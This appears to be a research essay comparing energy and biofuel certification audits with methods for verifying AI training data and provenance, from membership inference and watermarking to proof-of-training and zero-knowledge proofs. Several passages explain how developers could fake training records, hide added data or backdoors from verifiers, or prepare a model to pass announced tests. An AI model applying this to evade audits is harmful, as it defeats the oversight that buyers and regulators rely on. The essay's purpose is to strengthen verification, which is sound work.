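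In the GO system, AIB audits the issuing bodies. Under AIB's *Assessment Panels* (2021), it audits each new member after one year and then every three years. The other members take turns supplying a reviewer, and a professional reviewer paid by AIB leads the panel.

The reviewers visit the office that runs the registry. AIB's *Review Procedures* (2026) tell them to announce the subjects of the audit in advance but not the questions. They might ask staff to show how meter readings enter the registry, whether the people who inspect power plants are independent, or when the member refuses imported GOs. Each audit covers only a sample of the rules, but the aim is to cover all the main ones in three audits over about nine years.

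A member that puts off its audit owes €500 after six months and €1,000 after nine, which is trivial for a grid operator. AIB's serious penalties are blocking the member's exports after a year and disconnecting it from the hub after 18 months.

These audits are better at finding a badly run registry than a dishonest power plant. Each reviewer spends about three to five days on an audit, including preparation and writing the report, and nobody remeasures a plant's output.

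### When a country can refuse a GO

The country where a supplier wants to use a GO can also refuse to recognise it. Germany's environment agency hires the Öko-Institut and a law firm to examine other countries' systems, then decides whether there are "reasonable doubts" about the reliability or truth of their GOs.

The consultants found several departures from EU law in Cyprus. One subsidy programme might have ignored the income from GOs, so producers could have received support twice. The rules also allowed GOs for electricity that producers used themselves, though the issuing body said it did not issue any. The consultants still concluded that Germany could recognise Cypriot GOs, because none of these faults made the certificates false. That seems a sensible test, since refusing recognition would also punish producers who had done nothing wrong.

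Other countries check GOs less closely. Finland generally recognises all GOs from the EU and the European Economic Area, though a ministry can decide on individual cases, according to Fingrid's *AIB has suspended all exports from Icelandic EECS-GOs out of Iceland*. Germany's decisions matter more because it cancels more GOs than any other country. Germany also had more freedom to act on Icelandic GOs than on Chinese biodiesel, for which it needed the Commission's permission.

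### What the Court of Auditors found

In 2016, the European Court of Auditors concluded that the EU's system for certifying biofuels was "not fully reliable". Its main criticism was that the Commission recognised certification schemes for five years on the basis of their written rules and did not check whether the schemes followed them. The Commission could withdraw recognition after a serious breach, but without supervising the schemes it was unlikely to learn of one. It had no dedicated system for complaints about schemes, and its general complaints page accepted only those about national authorities.

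The schemes did not always follow their own rules. At one scheme, auditors had not visited any farmers, even though its standard sometimes required visits. From 2011 until at least 2014, schemes certified fuel as made from waste without properly checking where the waste came from. The Commission then advised them to trace the waste back to places such as restaurants, but the advice was not binding and had no deadline.

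A company that was refused a certificate could also go to another auditing firm without fixing the problem. The second firm was supposed to ask for the first firm's report, but if the two worked under different schemes and the company withheld the report, the second firm had no way to see it.

National statistics had similar weaknesses. Poland reported all its biofuel from 2011 to 2014 as sustainable, although Polish law did not require companies to prove it. France reported none of its biofuel as sustainable for 2011, when its certification system was not fully running.

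The EU has since tightened the rules. A 2015 amendment listed the raw materials that count double towards renewable energy targets, where previously each country had chosen them. The 2018 directive capped the contribution of used cooking oil and some animal fats at 1.7% of transport energy, partly because of the risk of fraud. The cap limits how much mislabelled fuel can count, though it doesn't make certificates more accurate. A 2022 regulation added guidance on classifying raw materials, and the Commission has built the Union Database to trace them.

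In *The EU's support for sustainable biofuels in transport* (2023), the Court still described the risk of fraud in used cooking oil as proven. In its reply, the Commission accepted the Court's recommendations, including one to assess by 2027 whether caps could help with other materials prone to fraud. But according to the same reply, the database starts tracking liquid fuels at the first collection point, one step after the restaurant.

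The producer also still chooses and pays the auditing firm.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether it matters who pays the auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that the researchers ran there with the state's pollution regulator.

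Since 1996, many of Gujarat's most polluting plants had needed an annual audit from a firm they hired themselves. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for a false report. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so many auditors were presumably skipping some.

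The researchers studied 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly chose about half for a new system. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. These "backchecks" were unannounced and typically took place about ten days after the audit.
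- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings.

To score an auditor, the researchers took the difference between the two readings for each pollutant and divided it by the standard deviation of the colleges' readings, a measure of how much they varied. They averaged the results for water pollutants (W) and air pollutants (A) separately, then combined them:

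score = (W + A) / 2

A score of zero meant the auditor's readings matched the colleges' on average, and a negative score meant the auditor had reported too little pollution. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

The other plants continued to hire their own auditors. Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to some of these plants so that the researchers could compare the two systems.

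Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and a suspicious number of readings were just below it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the auditors were responding to incentives, and that the researchers had not simply recruited more honest firms.

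Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

The experiment can't show how much of this was due to central payment, because the plants in the new system got all the changes at once. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody repeats the measurements, an auditor can take both the higher fee and a bribe. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even when somebody checks the readings. Random assignment does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the work.

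### Would it work across borders?

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results from Gujarat may not apply to other industries or countries. But biofuel and hydrogen certification have the conflict of interest that the experiment tried to remove, and the shopping around that the Court described is one way that conflict can do harm. AIB's audits of its members are closer to the new system in Gujarat, since members don't choose their reviewers or know the questions in advance.

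The Gujarat system would be harder to introduce for fuels. (The rest of this comparison is an inference.) Gujarat had a single regulator that could impose an auditor on every plant. If ISCC alone started assigning auditors at random, producers who objected could move to another scheme, so the Commission would probably have to make random assignment a condition of recognising any scheme.

Repeat visits are also harder abroad. Germany entitles its officials to attend any audit by a German certification body and makes the firm pay their travel costs for audits abroad. The Court objected to such national requirements because they undermine a common EU system. The requirements also depend on the other country's consent. In February 2026 Germany's federal agriculture and food agency published a list of countries that let it inspect biofuel producers. UFOP (2026), the German oil crop association,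 found it notable that Brazil and Singapore were missing.

A second audit also depends on what is left to check. A factory chimney can be tested again ten days after the first audit and probably emits much the same pollution, but a batch of biodiesel may already be in a vehicle's tank, so the second auditor would need a sealed sample from the first visit. Hydrogen is easier to recheck because the grid operator's electricity records remain long after the hydrogen has been used.

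Random assignment also requires enough qualified firms. Gujarat had 42 in the first year of the experiment, but a specialised market may have only a handful, and AI auditing might too at first. Even then, auditors could be paid centrally and a random sample of their audits could be rechecked.

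## How much about training can be read from the finished model?

A second auditor can test a sample of fuel or an AI model's weights to learn something about how the producer made them, but can't test electricity to find out where it came from.

### What a laboratory can find in a fuel

Living plants take up carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, from the air. It decays over thousands of years, so crude oil has none left. A laboratory can therefore measure what share of the carbon in a diesel sample came from recent plants, which is enough to catch a trader who sells fossil diesel as biodiesel.

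The same test would miss the fraud that Germany suspected in biodiesel from China. Palm oil and used cooking oil both come from recent plants, so their carbon-14 content is practically the same. The test doesn't work on hydrogen either, because hydrogen contains no carbon.

Authorities sometimes arrange for a trace in advance. EU countries tax diesel for some uses, such as heating, at a lower rate and require suppliers to add a chemical marker to that diesel. An inspector who finds the marker in a car's tank can tell without any paperwork that the driver has used the wrong fuel.

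Tests on AI models have similar strengths and weaknesses, though this comparison is an inference. They work best when somebody has added a marker before training and reveal little about ingredients nobody thought to look for.

### Testing for a particular text

Membership inference tests whether a particular text or record was in a model's training data. An early paper, *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016), treated it as a threat to privacy because it might reveal that a patient's record was in a hospital dataset. Authors and publishers now hope to use it as evidence.

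A model should predict the text of a novel in its training data slightly better than the text of a similar novel it wasn't trained on. The tester measures the model's prediction error on a novel and flags the novel as probable training data if the error is below some threshold.

Suppose a developer trained a model on 100 out of 1,000 novels, and a test correctly flags 60 of the 100. The test's usefulness depends on its false-positive rate, the share of unused novels that it also flags. If the rate is 1%, the test flags 9 of the 900 unused novels, so 60 of the 69 flagged novels (87%) were in the training data. If the rate is 20%, it flags 180 unused novels, so only 60 of the 240 flagged novels (25%) were in the data. An author whose novel is flagged can't judge how likely it is that the developer used it without knowing this rate.

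Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can measure how often a test for training data wrongly flags a text when applied to a large commercial model. Measuring this directly would require training the model repeatedly without a particular novel and counting how often the test flagged it anyway. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and retraining would be far too expensive even if they did.

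Researchers have tried to estimate the rate using texts published after the developer finished collecting data, but newer texts differ in other ways too. One benchmark treated Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as used in training and articles from after the start of 2023 as unused. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a simple program that had no access to the model and looked only at which words appeared identified 94.7% of the older articles at a false-positive rate of 5%. A membership test could therefore do well on this benchmark just by telling old articles from new ones.

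Comparing a published book with its author's unpublished drafts has a subtler flaw, because other web pages repeat details from the published book. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on the web but not on her books would still predict "Harry Potter" much better than "Leo Osborne", because the name appears so often in reviews and fan pages. The test could therefore make a developer look guilty even if they had carefully removed the books from the training data.

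Wang and colleagues made a fairer comparison using models whose developers had published the training data and its order. They took partly trained models and compared texts the models had already been trained on with texts that came later in the order. The order was random, so the two groups should not have differed in any other way. Six published tests did no better than chance at telling the groups apart on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best result was 2.5% of the used texts detected, on the smallest model.

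One of the strongest known tests also had limited success, so the earlier results may not be due only to poor tests. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried it in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The test compares how well models predict a text with and without it in their training data, which required training more than 4,000 models. They measured success as the chance that the test rates a random training text as more likely to have been used than a random unused one, where guessing scores 50%. Under typical training conditions, the score never reached 70%, and it was 55% for their largest model, which had about a billion weights. Repetition made texts easier to detect. When they trained a small model with two passes over half the data instead of one pass over all of it, the score rose from 62% to 74%.

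These models are small by current standards, and larger ones may reveal more about their training. But the test used 128 retrained models for each comparison, and no outside auditor could afford to retrain a leading commercial model that many times.

Developers can also weaken the evidence by rewording texts before training. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, found that membership tests perform worse after such rewording, and concluded that the tests are not sufficient evidence on their own. The paper also cites *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 American case about training on copyrighted books, in which the court relied on documents and the company's admissions and did not consider any technical analysis of the model.

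### Stronger evidence that a developer used some data

A planted text solves the problem of the unknown false-positive rate. Suppose a news site draws a random nine-digit number and hides it in the code of an article. There are N = 1 billion possible numbers. After a developer releases a model, the site ranks them by how well the model predicts each one, or estimates the real number's rank from a sample. If it accuses the developer only when its own number is among the top k, then, as Zhang and colleagues show:

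false-positive rate ≤ k / N

When k is 10 million, the rate is at most 1%. Nobody has to retrain the model, because the site chose the number at random and no other website has any reason to repeat it.

In *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) hid a signal in ordinary wording. They randomly chose 250 pairs of common words and had an AI model lightly edit 1,000 exam questions so that the words in each pair appeared together more often. They fine-tuned other models on the edited questions, then had each model write 20,000 questions and checked whether the chosen pairs appeared together more than other pairs did. With the false-positive rate limited to 5%, they detected the edited data in 58 of 60 runs.

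These experiments covered only fine-tuning of models with 2 to 9 billion weights. The signal could be too faint to detect if the same questions were a tiny part of a full training run. The owner must also plant the signal before the developer collects the data, so the method can't help with books already in circulation.

For existing collections, researchers can pool weak evidence from many texts. A test that barely beats chance on one article may become convincing over thousands, just as a coin's slight bias becomes clear after enough tosses. But researchers again need similar articles that the developer certainly did not use. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) warns that even a slight mismatch between the two sets can cause more false positives.

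*Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) describes a pooled test that needs only a language model's text output. The tester fine-tunes the model on part of the collection and measures how much its output changes, but still has to calibrate the result on data the model was not trained on. Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues avoid this in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) by generating the comparison set with another AI model. They estimated what share of a dataset a developer had used, with an average error below 10 percentage points for most of the models they tested. All were image generators, so it is unclear how well the approach would work for text.

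The most persuasive evidence is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word, because it is very unlikely to do so by chance. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave the commercial models Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 the opening words of the first Harry Potter book and asked them to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the book almost verbatim, and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%.

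That was an unusually good result. Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract eleven copyrighted books from four models, and most attempts recovered 10% of the text or less. A failed attempt shows little, because the model may have been trained on the book without retaining much of its wording, or its safeguards may block the request. Even a successful extraction doesn't show whether the developer bought the book or downloaded a pirated copy, which may be what a certificate is supposed to establish.

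### Testing whether one model descends from another

Many developers fine-tune weights that someone else has published. A training certificate for the fine-tuned model would depend partly on how the original developer trained the base model, so an auditor needs to know whether the developer started from an existing model.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use the order of the training data to test whether one model was derived from another. Developers usually shuffle their data, and models tend to predict texts from late in training slightly better than texts from early on. Traces of this pattern usually survive fine-tuning. The tester takes a sample of the original model's training texts and checks whether the suspect model predicts the later ones better. A developer who independently trained a model on the same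 texts would have shuffled them differently, so any correlation with the original order would be a coincidence.

The tester can calculate the exact probability of that coincidence. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 models that other people had fine-tuned from two open families, Pythia and OLMo. For all but six, the probability of such a strong correlation by chance was at most one in 100 million. The three weakest results came from models that had become much worse than their originals at predicting text.

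The tester needs at least part of the original training data, in training order, but few developers publish it. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of only some texts, such as Wikipedia articles. The tester also needs the probability the suspect model gives each word, but can estimate it from the model's text output.

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether a suspect model is derived from an original model, much as scholars trace the ancestry of manuscripts through shared copying errors. It selects multiple-choice questions that the original consistently gets wrong in a way that unrelated models rarely do, then counts how often the suspect gives the same wrong answers. The test requires the original's word probabilities but only text answers from the suspect, and it needs no training data. In one example, a fine-tuned version matched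 the original on 39 of 40 questions, and an unrelated model matched it on 10.

Across 770 pairs of models, the method detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%. A regulator who used it to screen 1,000 models, 50 of them derived from the original, would find about 44 of those 50 and wrongly flag about 10 others. That is accurate enough to decide which developers to question, but not to convict them. The error rates also apply only if nobody has altered the suspect model to defeat the test.

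A third method, *TokenPrint* (2026), compares the internal states of two models as they respond to 250 fixed prompts, which generally requires access to the weights. It has a 90% chance of ranking a related pair above an unrelated one. But models trained separately on identical data had a similarity score of 0.48, higher than the 0.39 for models fine-tuned from the same base. A high score may therefore mean that two developers used the same data rather than that one copied the other's weights.

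### What the tests can't show

All the tests for data look for a particular text or collection, so they can show that a developer used it, but not that the developer used nothing else. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) similarly argue that finding traces of the declared data doesn't rule out undeclared additions, and they propose collecting proof during training instead.

Suppose a developer trained a model on 100 books from a pirate library of a million. An auditor who tested 1,000 of the library's books at random would have only about a 10% chance of picking any of those 100, so she would probably miss the piracy even if her test never made a mistake. Records kept during training don't fully solve this problem, since Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, expect that any practical check of such records would almost certainly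 miss a difference of a few texts.

The finished model reveals even less about compute. An auditor can count the weights, but the file doesn't record how much text the developer ran through the model.

Safety work is even harder to confirm. An auditor can check whether a model refuses dangerous requests, but not how the developer got it to refuse. If the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities before release, the finished model holds no trace of those tests, because testing doesn't change its weights.

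### What spot tests could add to a certificate

Even so, a test can expose a mistake that everybody has overlooked. The documentation for a widely used Pythia model says that its developers removed duplicate texts from the training data. Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence that the developers had actually trained it on the version with the duplicates. An auditor who had read only the documentation would have approved it. But the test was possible only because the developers had published the training data and its order, so it could check good records but not replace them.

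Spot tests could play the same part in AI certification as the repeat measurements in Gujarat. The suggestions here are inferences. A developer would declare which model, if any, it started from and which collections it excluded. The auditor would then choose the tests without announcing them, because a developer who knew the questions could prepare the model to pass. Publishers could help by planting random texts in collections that developers promise not to use, much as fuel suppliers add a marker to low-tax diesel.

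If a result contradicted the declaration, the auditor would inspect the training records before accusing anyone. If the tests found nothing, the certificate should state which tests she ran and how often they miss. Otherwise, a buyer might take her failure to find pirated books as proof that the model wasn't trained on any.

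## Can a developer prove which data and steps produced a model?

Since tests on a finished model can't show that the developer used nothing beyond the declared data, someone has to record the training while it happens. The developer's own log isn't enough, because a developer who trained a model on pirated books could leave them out of the log. The record has to contain something outsiders can check and a dishonest developer would find hard to fake.

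Such a record is possible because training changes the weights in a series of small steps, and the last step produces the model that the developer releases. If the developer secretly added books to the training data, the final weights would differ from those that the declared data produce. An auditor who checked every step would notice the difference, but she would have to repeat the whole training run, which can cost tens of millions of dollars.

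### Proof-of-Training-Data

Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed the earliest method, "proof-of-learning", in 2021 to let a company show that it had trained a model itself and not stolen it. During training, the company saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at regular intervals. A thief who copied only the finished model would not have them. A verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and checks whether the weights come out nearly the same.

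In 2023 Choi and colleagues adapted the idea to a harder problem, which they called Proof-of-Training-Data. The developer has to convince the verifier that a particular set of data, and no other, produced the weights. Proof-of-learning only has to make forgery more expensive than honest training, because a thief is trying to save money. A developer hiding forbidden data might be willing to spend more on forgery than honest training would cost.

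Their method has five steps:

1. Before training, the developer computes a hash of each text in the training data. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anybody alters a single character of the text.
2. The developer combines these hashes with a number of its own choice and hashes the result. This gives the seed, from which a program generates the "random" choices in training. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the texts.
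3. During training, the developer saves checkpoints.
4. Afterwards, the verifier recomputes the seed and confirms that the starting weights and the order follow from it.
5. She runs quick tests on every segment between two checkpoints and repeats the training for any segment that looks suspicious.

Researchers had defeated proof-of-learning by choosing starting weights close to the finished model or by inventing texts that would push the weights in the direction they wanted. The seed prevents both. Under the new method, a forger can't choose the starting weights, and can't tailor a text to a particular moment in training because changing one text changes the seed, which changes the order of all the texts.

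The quick tests rely on a model's memory. Right after training on a text, a model predicts it unusually well, and then it gradually forgets. For a text d and a checkpoint with weights W, Choi and colleagues measure memorisation as:

M(d, W) = average error on unused texts − error on d

If the developer really used a batch of texts between checkpoints 7 and 8, M should jump for those texts at checkpoint 8.

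The verifier can also estimate how many of the declared texts the developer skipped. She takes some texts that the developer certainly did not use, measures the jump for each and finds the cut-off below which the lowest 10% fall. Skipped texts should behave like unused ones, so:

skipped share ≤ share of declared texts below the cut-off / 10%

If 2% of the declared texts fall below the cut-off, the developer skipped at most 20% of them. The verifier can use a high result to identify which segments to rerun, but such a result doesn't prove that the developer skipped anything.

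### What the tests caught and missed

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, on about 8.8 billion words and word fragments. They also examined published checkpoints of Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights. By testing only 1% of the texts in each segment, they kept the computation for the new tests to about 1.3% of that used in the original training, excluding reruns.

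They then simulated several frauds. In one, the developer joined the first half of one training run to the second half of another to hide the second model's earlier training. The weights jumped at the join, and later checkpoints had not memorised the texts from before it. Inventing intermediate checkpoints to smooth the jump didn't help, because those checkpoints had not memorised the texts they should have. The test for skipped texts could distinguish an honest segment from one in which the developer had skipped only 5% of the texts.

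Added texts matter most for a claim such as "no pirated books", but they were much harder to catch because a verifier can't test a model's memory of texts she doesn't know about. Even when the developer secretly added 50% more text to a segment, the memory test showed nothing unusual, and the only sign was that the weights had moved further than normal. Adding 5% of a different kind of material, computer code, also produced this sign, but a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't yet detect copyright violations, or small additions that plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off.

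The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, because those attempts don't exist when the developer has to compute the seed. This is a serious gap, since developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning to make their best models more capable. The verifier needs access to the developer's data, code and weights, so the developer has to trust her with its trade secrets.

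Choi and colleagues reported that their defences defeated every published attack on proof-of-learning, but offered no proof that new attacks would fail. In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) wrote that nobody had yet fixed the weakness in schemes based on repeating the training. They also broke a newer kind of scheme that looks only at statistical patterns in the checkpoints.

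Their own replacement doesn't need the training data. The verifier constructs artificial data that would move the weights along the same path, trains new models on them and measures how accurate those models are. If two companies claim the same model, the one whose record yields the more accurate models wins. This suits a dispute between an owner and a thief, but it would be hard to use for a training certificate, where there is normally no rival record to compare. (The last point is an inference.)

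### Why a rerun gives different weights

Training is difficult to repeat exactly, even for an honest developer. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of the calculations matters. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. Different types of graphics processor (GPU), the chip used for most AI training, split up long sums differently. The tiny rounding differences that result grow as training continues.

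In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same image classifier on three types of GPU, with the same seed and software. Its accuracy ranged from 89.9% to 90.7%. A verifier using a different type of GPU from the developer's therefore has to accept weights that don't quite match, and a forger could exploit that tolerance.

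Their solution is to calculate with more digits than the model needs and round at fixed points. When a result is close to the boundary between two rounded values, the developer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. This produced identical weights on all three types of GPU for models with up to 117 million weights.

Disputes are much easier to settle if repeating a training run produces identical weights. If the auditor's final weights differ from the developer's, the two can compare hashes of the checkpoint halfway through training, then halfway through whichever half contains the first disagreement, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, they need about ten comparisons to find the two consecutive checkpoints between which the runs diverged, and a judge has to repeat only the training between them. However, the auditor has to repeat the entire run first, which is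 realistic for a small fine-tuning job but not feasible for most auditors of a leading model.

Rerunning a segment on the same type of GPU is simpler, because the developer can force the chips to add numbers in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, put the overhead at 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs. One common way of dividing larger models among GPUs is still a problem, because the available settings for fixing the order slow communication between the chips by 64% to 89%.

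### Signed pipeline records

Another approach avoids reruns by having someone other than the developer watch the training. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a platform that trains the model itself, using the data, starting model and settings that the developer uploads. The platform hashes every input and output, notes the software it used and signs the resulting record. Anyone can check the signature with the platform's public key, then hash a copy of the model to confirm that it matches the record.

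The platform, rather than the developer, compiles the resulting AI bill of materials, much as a grid operator reads a wind farm's meter. Most documentation of AI models, such as the "model cards" that accompany downloadable models, contains whatever the developer chose to write.

Buyers have to trust the platform's operator, and trust that its signing key is secure and that no developer has broken into the system. Anyone who could run their own code there could falsify the record, so the platform accepts only a few approved training programs. So far, these produce simple models that classify items or predict numbers from tables and images. Vandendriessche and colleagues found that creating the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. They tested the platform on one consumer GPU and did not test it on a large language model.

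The low cost is encouraging, and a signed record would probably remain cheap for larger models, because hashing data takes far less work than training on them. The restrictions are the bigger obstacle. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform. But a leading developer uses its own code on thousands of GPUs, and it would be reluctant to hand the whole process to an outside organisation that allowed only approved programs. (This is an inference.)

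Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose an automatic gate that checks the signatures on a model's training record before a customer uses the model. The gate then admits, quarantines or blocks the file. They say the record should cover the data, the code, other software, the training settings, the hardware, and the times and logs of the run. Each claim in the record includes the hash of the exact model file, so nobody can attach the claim to another model. Tan and colleagues have not yet published measurements of this design, and they say it can't rule out subtle backdoors.

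A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true. A developer can falsify its own record before signing it as easily as it could falsify an unsigned one. The signature may still be useful to a customer in court, because the developer can't later deny having made the record.

### Secure hardware

A developer could keep its data and code on its own computers if the chips produced trustworthy records. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. In a process called attestation, the chip hashes the program before running it, then uses a secret key to sign a statement that this program, given this input, produced this output. The verifier uses the manufacturer's public information to confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip.

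Several research systems attest to the training process. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe Atlas, which uses Intel's secure hardware to log each stage in a ledger that nobody can rewrite. Another, Laminator, produces signed cards describing how a model was trained and how it behaves.

The verifier has to trust the chip and its manufacturer instead of the developer or an outside platform. Researchers have repeatedly compromised such hardware, and Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all security guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

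Secure hardware also slows training somewhat, especially when data move in and out of the protected area. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that a handful of companies make these chips, and that rival governments may not trust the same ones. They expect that chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install.

### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma wanted to let anyone check a training run without repeating it. Their program runs during training and records an entry at every step. Each entry contains a hash of the texts used in that step and fingerprints of the weights before and after the step. It also contains a hash of the previous entry and a signature made with a single-use key. Nobody can later delete, insert or rewrite an entry without breaking the chain of hashes.

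Once the developer has committed to an entry, a random draw decides whether the program repeats that step and compares the results. In the main experiments it repeated 1% of steps. The developer can't predict which ones, and can't keep restarting until the draws are favourable, because an abandoned run counts as a failure. If repeating a false step always exposes it, the chance that k false steps all escape is:

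0.99^k

For 100 false steps this is 37%, and for 500 it is less than 1%. The paper's formal guarantee is weaker, because it allows for a developer who changes the weights in ways that the fingerprint doesn't capture. When Liu and Sharma tried this, they could not meaningfully change the model's output without being detected.

They also inserted, removed and swapped texts in a small model's training. The record exposed the tampering almost every time when the amount was large enough, according to earlier research, to plant harmful behaviour. It was much better than the 2023 method at detecting added texts.

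However, those experiments spread the tampering evenly over the run. A single false step has a 99% chance of escaping the draw. A developer might try to use that one step to swap in weights trained on other data. A verifier could guard against this by also measuring how far the weights moved in each step, as Choi and colleagues did between checkpoints. (The attack and the remedy are both inferences from the published method.)

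Outsiders can search the record, which is the most useful feature for a training certificate. The program stores a hash of every passage above a minimum length, so an author can hash passages from her book and look for matches. A match shows that the developer used the passage, and if there is no match and the record is sound, the developer did not use it in that form. Even if the developer publishes only the weights, the record can show that the questions in a test were not in the training data.

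The phrase "in that form" matters, because a hash finds only exact copies. If the developer reworded the book before training, the search would find nothing. (This too is an inference, from how hashes work.)

Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. For the largest, which they split between two GPUs, training took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory. Repeating the run would take much more computation. But if costs rose in proportion to time, the extra time could still add as much as $19 million to a $100 million training run, so a developer would want a good reason to pay for it.

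The verifier has to trust the recording program, which runs on the developer's own computer, despite the paper's subtitle, "trusting the training without trusting the trainer". The formal proof assumes that strong cryptography protects the program. The fast version that Liu and Sharma tested relies instead on scrambled code, which they assume a developer can't alter or copy, and on "best-effort" protection for other parts of the software. These protections may be enough for academic competitions, but a large company trying to avoid a lawsuit would have more money and a much stronger motive to break them.

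The record also doesn't cover anything before the first step. If a developer fine-tunes an existing model, the certificate describes the fine-tuning but not how someone else trained the original. Developers could also hide data in the training code, so the program measures the code's size to rule out a large hidden dataset.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data. The developer first publishes cryptographic commitments, which are short codes that fix the content of the training data and weights without disclosing it. The developer then translates the training step into a huge set of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them.

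A technique called sumcheck lets the verifier check the equations without going through them one by one. Suppose the developer claims to know the total of about a billion numbers. Sumcheck tests this claim in about 30 rounds, each of which halves the problem. In every round the verifier sends a random challenge, and the developer has to give an answer consistent with its earlier ones. A developer with a false total would almost certainly contradict itself. Checking a typical proof takes the verifier only milliseconds to seconds. She has to rely on the cryptography and on the equations being written correctly, but she doesn't have to trust the developer, an auditor or a chip manufacturer.

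The developer does nearly all the work. *zkDL* (2023) presented what it called the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training, for networks with tens of millions of weights. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images.

Newer systems handle much larger models, but only for fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that one system takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove each training step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds a step, a 1,000-step fine-tuning job that normally takes about four minutes would need nearly three days of proving. Another system in their survey takes 17 to 31 seconds a step, using two to four GPUs.

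Memory is also a limit. The proof has to account for every intermediate result, and one step of a model with 7 billion weights produces about 2.9 terabytes of them. A GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory can handle this only because the program processes the model one layer at a time.

A company could accept these costs for a short fine-tuning job on sensitive data, such as medical records. Training a leading model from scratch involves far more steps, and each one changes all the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that existing methods would add about 500,000 times the cost of training.

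They argue that a different design could reduce the developer's overhead during training to between 2% and 10%. The developer would commit in advance to the data and the model's starting weights and design, then publish hashes of intermediate results during training. A device on the network cables would independently record the traffic between computers. An auditor would later choose steps at random, and the developer would rerun them and prove that samples of the arithmetic matched the hashes and the traffic.

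The 2% to 10% estimate is for a model with 405 billion weights and leaves out the work of producing the proofs. Nobody has built the system. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expected a working prototype to take about three years, and they listed 13 unsolved problems. Their first version would not cover reinforcement learning, or models that use only some of their weights for each word, a design that many leading developers have adopted. Proving only random samples looks like a sensible idea to research, but it cannot yet support a certificate.

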